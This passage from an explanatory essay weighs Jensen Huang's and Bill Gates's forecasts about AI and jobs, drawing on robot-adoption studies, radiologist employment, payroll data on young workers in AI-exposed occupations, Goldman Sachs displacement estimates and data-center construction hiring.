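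Gates accepts that demand can grow. In January 2026 he said that AI makes software developers at least twice as efficient, and he recalled that the market for computing expanded as computing became cheaper, according to eWeek's *Bill Gates*. He still expects a net loss of software jobs. Even if the world needs a trillion lines of code, Huang will be right about software only if people have enough work deciding what the code is for and making sure it works.

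### Growing at rivals' expense

Huang runs a company that has grown very quickly, and most of his examples are of growing companies. But a company can grow by taking customers from others, in which case total employment rises by less than the company's own hiring, or not at all.

Suppose ten firms each employ 100 accountants and prepare 1,000 tax returns a week. One firm adopts AI that doubles its accountants' productivity. It lowers its price a little and wins 2,000 returns a week from the other nine. It now prepares 3,000 returns with 150 accountants, and its rivals prepare the remaining 7,000 with 700. The first firm has hired 50 people, but the industry has shrunk from 1,000 jobs to 850.

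Anyone who visited only the successful firm would conclude that AI creates jobs. If all ten firms adopted the same AI, none would have an advantage over the others, and 500 accountants could do all the work unless the market grew.

*The AI Layoff Trap* argues that the hope of winning customers from rivals can nevertheless push companies to automate more than would be best for them as a group. In a version of its model with more productive AI, each firm expects to gain market share by automating more jobs. But total sales don't grow, because they depend on what workers earn, so the firms' gains from one another cancel out. The paper doesn't conclude that better AI makes society poorer overall.

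Demand is more elastic for a single firm than for its industry because customers can switch between firms. A lower price won't make a family file a second tax return, but the family may switch accountants to save $20. Managers who see their own sales jump after a price cut can easily overestimate how much the whole market would grow if every firm cut prices.

### Factory robots in Spain and France

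The best evidence on what happens after companies automate comes from factories that bought robots. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) used surveys of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. The sample covered about 5,500 firms, according to Dhoul, and Aarhus University's *Robots create more jobs* describes it as representative of the sector.

Firms that adopt robots usually differ from other firms beforehand, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Koch and colleagues instead compared how each group changed over time, giving more weight to the non-adopters that had most resembled the adopters before adoption. Within four years, adopting robots raised a firm's output by 20 to 25 percent and its employment by about 10 percent, while labor's share of its costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Output grew faster than employment, so these firms became more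 productive and still hired, as Huang says companies do.

The same study found substantial job losses at firms that did not adopt robots, so the 10 percent figure may partly reflect jobs moving from one firm to another. If an adopter grows from 100 workers to 105 by taking business from a similar firm, which shrinks from 100 to 95, the difference between them is about 10 percent, but total employment has not changed.

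Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, examined competitors more directly. Of the 55,390 French firms in their sample, 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they accounted for 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Hours worked at the adopters rose by 10.9 percent and wages rose modestly, according to MIT News. Across an industry, however, a 20-percentage-point rise in robot use was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in employment.

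Total employment can fall while adopters grow if other firms lose enough workers. As a rough example, suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 200 of them at adopters. If the adopters grow by 10.9 percent, to 222 workers, and total employment falls by 3.2 percent, to 968, the other firms must shrink from 800 workers to 746, a loss of about 7 percent.

Neither study fully establishes what caused the hiring. A company that wins a large order may buy robots and take on workers at the same time, when it would have hired the workers anyway. This could make automation look better for employment than it is. The studies may also understate the benefits, because neither includes jobs that lower prices may have created in other industries. Some of the jobs lost may be in other countries, if a country's factories take orders from foreign competitors.

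The French study is still a serious problem for Huang's central claim. More productive companies hired more people, as he says, but employment in their industries fell.

### Early results from companies using AI

Factory robots do a narrow range of physical tasks, so companies that adopt AI may behave differently. The economists Menaka Hampole, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Lawrence Schmidt and Bryan Seegmiller studied American companies from 2010 to 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025). Companies needed fewer people in occupations whose tasks AI could do. The effect was weaker where AI could do only some of the tasks, because workers put more effort into the rest. Companies that became more productive also employed more people across all their occupations. These effects largely offset one another, so total employment changed little.

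This is the closest thing to a direct test of Huang's distinction between tasks and jobs. It supports him for that period, but most of the period came before companies could buy AI that writes, programs and answers customers.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied the chatbots that came next in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked the answers to official employment records. By 2024 the chatbots had not significantly affected earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

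Both forecasts are compatible with that finding. The Danish workers saved an average of only 2.8 percent of their time. By the simple formula, that gain would raise employment by about 1.4 percent if the elasticity were 1.5, or lower it by about the same amount if it were 0.5, and either change would be hard to see in the records. Gates is also forecasting what will happen once AI needs no supervision, and the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 needed a lot.

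### What happened to radiologists

Huang's favorite evidence is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hinton later told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly.

The number of practicing radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 12 percent from 2010 to 2022, according to research that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Huang attributes the growth to AI. In *'Don't leave': Jensen Huang challenges billionaire class*, Munis (2026) reports that Huang told a Stanford audience in April 2026 that AI now assists with every scan, which lets hospitals treat more patients, earn more and hire more radiologists.

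The dates do not fit that explanation well. Half of the period had passed before Hinton made his prediction, and near the end of it, in 2020, only about 30 percent of radiologists surveyed by the American College of Radiology said they used AI in their work.

American radiologists also normally train for nine years after college, spending four in medical school, one in general clinical training and four in a radiology residency. Someone who began practicing in 2022 would usually have entered medical school by 2013, so hospitals could not have trained many more radiologists by 2022 in response to AI.

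Aging is a simpler explanation for much of the demand. The number of Americans aged 65 or over grew by more than 40 percent between 2010 and 2022, while the total population grew by about 8 percent. Older people have more cancers, strokes and fractures, and doctors order more scans for them. Scanners also improved, and doctors found more uses for them. Hospitals would have needed more radiologists over these years even without AI.

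Training places limited how far the profession could grow. Medicare pays for much of the training of American doctors, and Congress capped the number of places it supports in 1997, though it has since added some. The projections to 2055 reflect this limit, with the number of radiologists growing by 25.7 percent if residency places stay level and by 40.3 percent if they keep expanding. Over about three decades, that is between 0.7 and 1.1 percent a year, much the same as the growth from 2010 to 2022. The projections cover only the supply of radiologists, so they do not show how many radiologists hospitals would want if AI could do most of the work.

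More recent figures do point to a shortage of radiologists. The journalist Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programs offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. She put radiologists' average income at $520,000, about 48 percent higher than in 2015. Pay would be unlikely to rise so much if hospitals expected to need fewer radiologists soon. The figures count against Hinton's prediction, but they do not show that AI caused the demand, because a growing number of older patients and a limited supply of doctors would also raise pay.

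The law also protects radiologists. Only licensed doctors may practice medicine, and federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. A hospital cannot let software issue the diagnosis on its own, however accurate the software becomes. So Huang's best example of a job that survived AI is one the law already partly reserves for people, much as Gates proposes for other work.

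### Clearing the backlog

AI may well be helping hospitals treat more patients now. The backlog Huang describes would explain why they have not cut staff in response, but it can run out.

Suppose a hospital's 10 radiologists handle 100 patients a week, 100 new patients arrive each week, and 1,000 are already waiting. If AI doubles what each radiologist can do, the hospital can see 200 patients a week and clear the waiting list in 10 weeks. After that, five radiologists can handle the 100 new patients a week, unless doctors start ordering more scans.

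Doctors would probably order more scans if AI made reading them faster, since a scan is more useful when the result comes back the next day than when it takes a month. But lower prices may increase demand less than in other industries. Patients with insurance often pay little of the cost, and Medicare sets the fees it pays for reading a scan. Even if AI halved the cost of reading, patients might see no change in price, and the hospital or radiology practice could keep the difference.

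Much of a radiologist's work would remain even if AI read every scan. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and, in some cases, carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that they would turn to these tasks if AI took over the reading. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI did all the interpreting, each radiologist could handle about 56 percent more patients, so employment would hold steady only if the number of patients rose by as much.

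Hinton's prediction does support one of Huang's practical concerns, that similar warnings will now discourage young people from becoming software engineers. Had hospitals taken Hinton's advice in 2016, they would have run out of new radiologists within a few years, and restoring the supply would have taken years more. But a student who trains for ten years because of Huang's forecast would also be badly hurt if it turned out to be wrong.

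### Occupations without the same protection

Few of the occupations that worry Gates share all of radiology's advantages. The table gives a rough comparison for the United States.

| Occupation | Does the law require a qualified person? | Is much of the job outside the tasks AI can do? | Is demand growing for other reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Yes | Yes | Yes, because patients are aging |
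| Family doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes, because patients are aging |
| Lawyer | For court work and legal advice | Yes | Not clearly |
| Software engineer | Usually not | Yes, for now | Yes, as more products use software |
| Bookkeeper | No | Some | No |
| Telephone agent | No | Little | No |

Family doctors come closest. Many nurses are in a similar position, because they need a license and much of their work is physical. Lawyers have legal protection for part of their work, but the paralegals who prepare their documents have much less. A law firm could take on more clients with the same number of lawyers and fewer paralegals.

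Software engineers are a better test of Huang's argument than radiologists, because hardly any laws require companies to employ software engineers. If their numbers kept growing after AI could do most programming without supervision, demand would be the likely reason. The result wouldn't necessarily apply to work such as bookkeeping, because a business wouldn't need twice as much bookkeeping if the price halved.

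Telephone agents have the least protection. Companies could answer more calls if each cost less, but customers mostly call because something has gone wrong, so a company that improves its products will receive fewer calls. The United States has fewer than 50,000 radiologists and more than 2.5 million customer service representatives, many of whom answer phones.

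## What has happened to young workers in exposed occupations

*Exposed occupations*, such as customer service and software development, are those in which current AI can do a large share of the tasks. Fewer young Americans work in these occupations than in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while their older colleagues' employment has held up. Gates cites this pattern as evidence that AI is already reducing employment. His source is probably *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study that first appeared in August 2025 and was last updated two weeks before his essay.

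### Payroll records and exposure ratings

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed group of those companies, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. The payroll records make it possible to compare 23-year-old programmers with 45-year-old ones, which household surveys are usually too small to do. The sample overrepresents large companies and manufacturers and underrepresents shops and restaurants. About 30 percent of the records lack a job title, which the economists fill in where they can from the same person's other months.

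The study takes its main measure of exposure from earlier research, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 model rated how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model. The study then sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. A high rating means that AI could do much of the work, whether or not any employer uses it that way.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 110). The shortfall was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the same two groups rose by about 10 percent.

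Gates is therefore right about the pattern, but only about half of the shortfall comes from a fall in employment. The rest comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent.

### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations opened because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed them at a higher rate. The share of young workers leaving exposed jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed occupations.

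A hiring slump complicates the comparison with older workers. When companies hire and dismiss few people, those with jobs keep them, and those looking for a first job suffer most. Exposed occupations also tend to require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A general slump could therefore reduce the number of young people in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

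Their most direct evidence about AI comes from records of how people use the chatbot Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but was flat or rising where people mostly work through tasks with it. The link between automation and falling employment is strongest for the youngest workers and weakens steadily with age, a pattern that a rise in interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously produce.

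One possible reason is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures than at what they learn through years of practice. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. If this is right, experience protects older workers only while AI remains worse at the skills gained through practice, and Gates expects AI to keep improving.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

The economists call their results early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap's size depends heavily on the comparison. The table shows how far employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth.

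| Data and adjustment | Period | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, no adjustment | November 2022 to June 2026 | 18 |
| ADP, adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | Same | 18 |
| ADP, adjusted for remote work | Same | 15 |
| ADP, adjusted for share of college graduates | Same | 9 |
| ADP, no adjustment | 2022 to 2024 | 13 |
| National survey, no adjustment | 2022 to 2024 | 2, which could be chance |

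Rising interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, since adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them hardly changes it. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, but the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, so it may not fully capture what happened in 2022.

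Technology companies also had reasons unrelated to AI to hire less. Many had hired heavily during the pandemic, and from 2022 a change in tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Excluding technology companies or computer occupations makes little difference to the results, so neither the earlier hiring nor the tax change can explain most of the gap.

Education matters more, since adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap. Part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI if the pandemic left young graduates less well prepared. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes some of AI's effect from the estimate.

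The timing also complicates the case that AI caused the decline. Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and by June 2026 they had lost another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction after the pandemic boom should have stopped near the old level. That is a good reason to look for another cause, but the decline averaged roughly five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so the release did not obviously speed it up. Few companies could have reorganized their work around AI in 2023, and anyone who dates serious adoption to 2024 or later must explain why so much of the decline came earlier.

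Comparing workers within the same company should help, because it removes anything that affects the whole company at once. For example, if a bank loses customers and cuts all its hiring by a tenth, comparing its young analysts with its young security guards in the same month removes the effect of that cut. Earlier versions of the study led with this comparison, which showed a relative decline of 13 percent in the data to July 2025 and 16 percent two months later. In the newest version, the results are still in the same direction, but their precision depends on which companies are included, and they changed more than the simple figures did when the economists improved their data. The economists accept in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), that this raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how far the results apply outside the sample.

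The national survey in the table adds to that doubt. Its results are close to ADP's for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The two sources differ mainly on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed jobs. Part of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The case for an AI effect is therefore much stronger for white-collar industries than for the whole economy.

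Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab, a research center at Yale, and the Brookings Institution have tracked American occupations since ChatGPT's release. Jacobs reports in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment* that the mix of occupations was not changing unusually fast. Young graduates were struggling to find work, but the pattern was similar among graduates aged 25 to 29. According to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*, the analysis covered the 33 months to about August 2025 and found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

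The Stanford economists agree with Yale about the whole economy. In their sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent over the period, compared with 6 percent overall. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them had exposed jobs in November 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among those workers is about 1 percent of all employment, which could easily go unnoticed in a national total, especially if some of the missing young workers found other jobs.

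Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Denmark is harder to reconcile with the Stanford results, because it ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent on earnings and hours. But they surveyed people who already had jobs, so their main comparison would largely miss people who weren't hired. Their results also stop in 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Some evidence from France is closer to the Stanford pattern. Employment of 15- to 29-year-olds in the French computing industry fell by 7.4 percent in the year to the end of 2025, while the industry's output kept growing, according to national statistics office figures cited by Clubic.

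In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared junior employment at companies that adopted generative AI with junior employment at other companies. They used résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies, and counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other companies, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept rising.

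This uses different data to support the Stanford finding about hiring, and it measures something closer to actual use of AI. But companies that advertise for AI specialists differ from others in many ways, and may have been planning to employ fewer juniors anyway. The decline also began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to have taken over much of the juniors' work. Some companies may have stopped hiring them because of what they expected AI to do.

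Employers report a similar difference by age. In a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, nearly half of the employers that had made AI-related cuts said younger workers had suffered more, while 9 percent said older or more experienced workers had. But only 11 percent of employers using AI had reduced their workforce in the previous year, and only some of those gave AI as a major reason, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*.

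### The American job market at the end of 2026

Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). It fell even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, because the workforce is shrinking. The workforce lost about 1.04 million people in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*, and economists suggest retirements and tighter immigration as reasons. The economy added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025. Economists think it now needs only zero to 40,000 a month to keep up with the working-age population, according to Reuters' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November*.

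Few workers are losing their jobs. In late November, new claims for unemployment benefits fell to their lowest level in more than 57 years. But Reuters describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the job market. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.6 percent, when the national rate was 4.2 percent, according to the Miami Herald's July article *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans*. Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than other workers, but they lost that advantage before ChatGPT was released, so AI cannot be the only reason.

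Long-term unemployment was also still rising in August, as Gould (2026) notes in *Hiring rebounded in August*. If the rise continued, it would matter to Gates's case, because people permanently replaced by machines would stay out of work for a long time. But long job searches are also normal when companies hire little, whatever the reason.

### Goldman Sachs's monthly estimates

In April 2026, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. Elsie Peng, who wrote the analysis, combined a score for how easily AI could replace workers in each occupation with an index of how much it could help them. She estimated that replacement removed about 25,000 jobs a month and that help from AI added about 9,000. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) says the true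 loss was probably smaller, because the method does not fully count data center construction or the extra spending that comes from higher productivity. A similar calculation by Morgan Stanley also found that AI raised unemployment by at most 0.1 percentage points, according to Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026).

By June, Goldman's estimate had fallen to about 11,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, attributes the improvement to hiring for data center construction. But in a December article, *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he describes the 11,000 as a loss in industries affected by AI, which would exclude most construction workers. The two estimates may measure different things, so the lower one is weak evidence that job losses are shrinking. Goldman's Joseph Briggs gave a range of 10,000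 to 15,000 a month on the bank's podcast, after adding up the effects in fields such as technology, management consulting and graphic design.

An October update found that employment in the most exposed service industries was about 10,000 jobs below its long-term trend over three months. Compared with the pre-pandemic average, unemployment among entry-level workers had also risen 0.6 points relative to that of experienced workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley*. By December, young technology workers had a higher unemployment rate than technology workers overall, although the two rates had been about the same in the spring.

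The bank also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies publicly blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count excludes canceled vacancies, where the Stanford economists find most of the effect. It can also be too high, since some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The monthly figures vary too much to show a trend. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*.

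### Fifteen million displaced workers

Goldman's best-known forecast is that AI will displace about 9 percent of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. Briggs started from the bank's assumption that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. In the past, each 1 percent gain from new technology raised the rate of job destruction by about half a percentage point over two years. Exactly half a point would give 7.5 percent, so he must have used a figure closer to 0.6.

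The bank's estimate in August 2025 was 6 to 7 percent. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026) attributes much of the increase to a new method, which also counts people who quickly find another job or stop looking. The latest estimate, from October 2026, adds that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent.

A displaced worker may soon find another job. A bookkeeper who loses a job in March and starts at a clinic in June has been displaced, but the number of people with jobs is the same as before. Gates predicts instead that the economy will permanently have fewer jobs, which Briggs rejects. Briggs said on Goldman Sachs's podcast that American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million. Displacing 15 million people over a decade means 1.5 million a year, so creating jobs 5 percent faster would be enough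 to absorb them. He expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year.

The forecast is therefore closer to Huang's view than to Gates's, despite the alarming headlines. It also assumes that technology will create new work for people as it has before, which Gates disputes. Even a full recovery in the number of jobs would not make up for every worker's loss. Goldman found that people displaced by past automation often lost more income than others who lost their jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'*.

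Acemoglu, whose work on robots supports a tax on some automation, told the same podcast that he expects a net loss of less than 2 to 4 percent of jobs within five years. Four percent would be about 6.4 million jobs. He thinks the losses could be larger over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of helping them. This is milder than Gates's forecast, and Acemoglu attributes the losses to choices that companies could still change.

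### Projecting a small effect over ten years

So far, Gates can point to a decline in entry-level jobs in exposed occupations, probably caused in part by AI, but not to a fall in total employment. Huang can point to rising employment among experienced workers in the same occupations. He can also point to white-collar industries, which were still adding jobs in October, though slowly, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Was Supposed to Come for Our Jobs* (2026). But total employment changes for many reasons besides AI, so its growth is not evidence that AI creates more jobs than it eliminates.

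If the loss stayed at 11,000 jobs a month, the total would reach about 1.3 million after ten years, less than 1 percent of American employment. If the monthly loss doubled every year, the total would reach nearly 17 million after seven years. One year of figures is not enough to show which path the losses are following. Gates expects large losses only once AI can work unsupervised, so he would predict small losses for now. Huang would also predict some losses.

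Only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, and new kinds of jobs take time to appear. It is therefore too early to treat the lack of such jobs as strong evidence against Huang, or the lack of mass unemployment as strong evidence against Gates.

Low unemployment may be hiding part of the effect. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Briggs's analysis of the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. The share held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 without returning to its earlier level. Across 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If companies treat AI the same way, many will wait for the next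 recession to cut the jobs it can do.

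## Jobs building data centers and chip plants

Companies have been hiring fewer young people for office jobs that AI can do, while builders have struggled to find enough electricians. When Huang said that "hundreds of thousands of jobs are being created as we speak", he was talking about chip plants, computer plants and data centers. The construction figures roughly support this claim if he meant the total since the boom began, but not if he meant a single year.

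### Counting the jobs

There is no official count of the people who build data centers. The best substitute is an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists, who look at the kinds of construction that data centers need most, such as electrical work and cooling systems. Lichtenberg reports that in December 2026 they estimated employment in those fields at 319,000 above the broader construction trend since 2022, an average of about 80,000 jobs a year. The 319,000 jobs equal just under 4 percent of American construction employment, which ACHR News (2026) put at 8.34 million in May.

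Because Goldman's estimate is relative to a trend, it can rise even when nobody is hired. If the data center trades grow from 1,000 workers to 1,060 while the trend falls by 2 percent, to 980, the estimate is 80 jobs, although the trades have added only 60 workers. The estimate rose by 107,000 between June and December, more than the whole construction industry added in a year. Weak homebuilding or revised data probably explains part of that increase.

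The official figures fit the slower pace. Construction employment grew by 93,000 in the year to November, according to Contractor's *Construction Unemployment Falls to 3.2%, Putting Pressure on Wages* (2026). Specialist contractors on non-residential buildings, including electricians and plumbers, accounted for about 81,000 of those jobs, or 87 percent. Not all of this work is for AI, since some of these contractors work on hospitals and schools, and some data centers mainly run websites or store files. But spending on data center construction nearly doubled in a year, to an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, while spending on other non-residential building was flat (Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026)). AI is therefore probably the main reason construction employment is growing.

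Some of the new data center workers used to build houses. Scotty Wristen, an electrician in Abilene, Texas, told CNBC about a company that lost 42 workers in one day, and said data centers pay "at least triple what I can pay", according to Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026). When a worker changes jobs this way, total employment rises only if someone new takes the old job. But competition from data centers can't explain most of the weakness in other construction. In the first seven months of 2026, data center construction grew by about $9 billion while other private construction fell by about $46 billion, according to Infobae's *La IA ya creó más de 750 mil empleos en Estados Unidos* (2026). High interest rates are a likelier cause. Goldman also found that the AI boom displaces less other investment than one might expect, according to Axios' *Quantifying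 the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026).

Huang told Britain's Channel 4 News in September 2025 that the skilled trades would have to keep "doubling and doubling and doubling every single year", as Fore reports. American electrical contractors employed 1.119 million people that December, only 1.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *US Construction, Electrical Contractors Employees* (2026).

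### Factories

The evidence for reindustrialization is weaker. American factories cut 113,000 jobs in 2025 and added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, so they employed slightly fewer people than at the start of 2025. Makers of computers and electronic products added 3,300 jobs in November, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). AI has probably helped the recovery, but IBTimes UK points out that the federal figures don't show how many of the new factory jobs are connected with AI.

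Companies are also building chip plants for reasons other than AI. Intel broke ground on one in Ohio in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, with the help of federal subsidies. It planned to start production in 2025 but has postponed the start to 2030 or 2031, according to WVXU's *Sen. Moreno* (2026). Huang's list therefore includes jobs that owe a lot to government policy, and some that may not exist for years.

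### The campus at Piketon

The largest project Nvidia is backing is also in Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon. SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will rent it. OpenAI (2026) expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years, to 2032, and 2,500 permanent jobs. The first part should open in 2028.

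Nvidia's commitment of up to $105 billion is a guarantee, so it will pay most of it only if something goes wrong. The guarantee covers part of OpenAI's lease and power payments and promises a minimum value for the site if OpenAI defaults, according to ConstructConnect. Nvidia's direct investment is much smaller, at $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In a blog post quoted by the National Association of Manufacturers, Huang explained that AI companies have extraordinary demand for computing but "many are growing faster than their balance sheets" can support. In return for Nvidia's backing, the campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment.

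Data centers need many people to build them and few to run them. The table compares the developers' projections for two data center sites with Intel's original plan for its Ohio plant.

| Site | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Permanent jobs per 100 construction jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piketon, full campus | 35,000 | 2,500 | 7 |
| Piketon, first phase | 4,000 | 300–400 | 8–10 |
| QTS data center, Eagle Mountain, Utah | 2,000–3,000 | 100–200 | 3–10 |
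| Intel chip plant, Ohio | 7,000 | 3,000 | 43 |

If reindustrialization means lasting industrial jobs, a chip plant contributes far more of them for each construction job than a data center does.

The 35,000 workers are unlikely to all be at Piketon at the same time. The consulting firm Chmura cites a study that found construction peaks at 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt and takes 18 to 36 months per building. At that rate, Piketon's 8,000 megawatts would need 5,600 to 16,000 workers even if all the buildings went up at once. OpenAI may be counting everyone who works there over the six years, or including workers who build the new power plants and transmission lines.

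The table understates the importance of the permanent jobs, which last longer than the construction jobs. If each construction job lasted two years, the 35,000 jobs would provide 70,000 years of work. The 2,500 permanent jobs would provide 50,000 years over the 20-year lease that OpenAI describes, or 25,000 years over the ten years reported in Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

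Some of the jobs pay very well for the area, where the median household income is about $55,000. Fore found SB Energy advertising for a project manager at $140,000 to $170,000. Few of the jobs will be for managers, but other workers should also earn more than usual. Data center construction pays up to 30 percent more than typical construction, according to ITIF (2026).

Fewer than 27,000 people live in the area, so most of the construction workers will have to come from elsewhere. For a place that small, 2,500 permanent jobs would be a lot if local people got them. OpenAI and SB Energy say they will prioritize local workers and contractors, and OpenAI has promised to publish a yearly report on local hiring.

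Earlier data centers helped local employment. A comparison of counties before and after their first data center opened, published by Fortune (2026), found that local employment rose by about 0.9 percent in the first three years and roughly 3.5 percent in the longer term. Companies may build data centers in places that are already growing, so *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* looked at counties where the terrain and older fiber-optic routes made building them convenient. It also found gains in total and construction employment. But the gains in the Fortune comparison were more likely in places that already had many contractors and other businesses nearby, which puts rural Piketon at a disadvantage.

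Another study, from MIT, found that data centers added about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt of capacity after three to five years, mostly in warehousing, transportation and professional services, according to BGR's *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*. At that rate, the Piketon campus would create almost 22,000 jobs, nearly one for every resident. The study covers data centers that opened by 2023, and its average is unlikely to hold for a campus this large.

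### QTS and the shortage of electricians

QTS, a data center company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, is growing much faster than the industry as a whole. Fore reports that QTS had roughly 10,000 workers on its sites a year ago and expects 40,000 by the end of 2026. On its website, QTS says the 40,000 includes the expected peak number of workers on its sites, its own employees, and the jobs it supports at suppliers and in local economies. The number of workers on its sites may therefore grow by much less than 30,000.

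Building data centers and chip plants also supports jobs at suppliers and local shops, but a fair comparison would subtract the jobs those kinds of businesses lose when AI replaces workers. An electrician who starts at a data center spends more at local restaurants, and a call-center worker who loses a job spends less.

Fore also cites an estimate that the United States will need 130,000 more electrical workers by 2030. Electrical contractors added about 15,000 employees in 2025. Five more years at that pace would add 75,000, a little more than half the number needed, while older electricians retire.

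Builders' estimates of the shortage may be too high. Their trade association, Associated Builders and Contractors, said in early 2026 that the industry needed 349,000 more workers that year, but only 259,000 construction jobs were unfilled at the end of October, according to Contractor's *Construction Job Openings Fall to 259,000 in October*. Still, Huang is right that there is a shortage. Unemployment in construction was 3.2 percent in November, the lowest for that month since at least 2000. Construction wages had risen 4.7 percent in a year, compared with 3.1 percent across all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026).

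### From a law office to a building site

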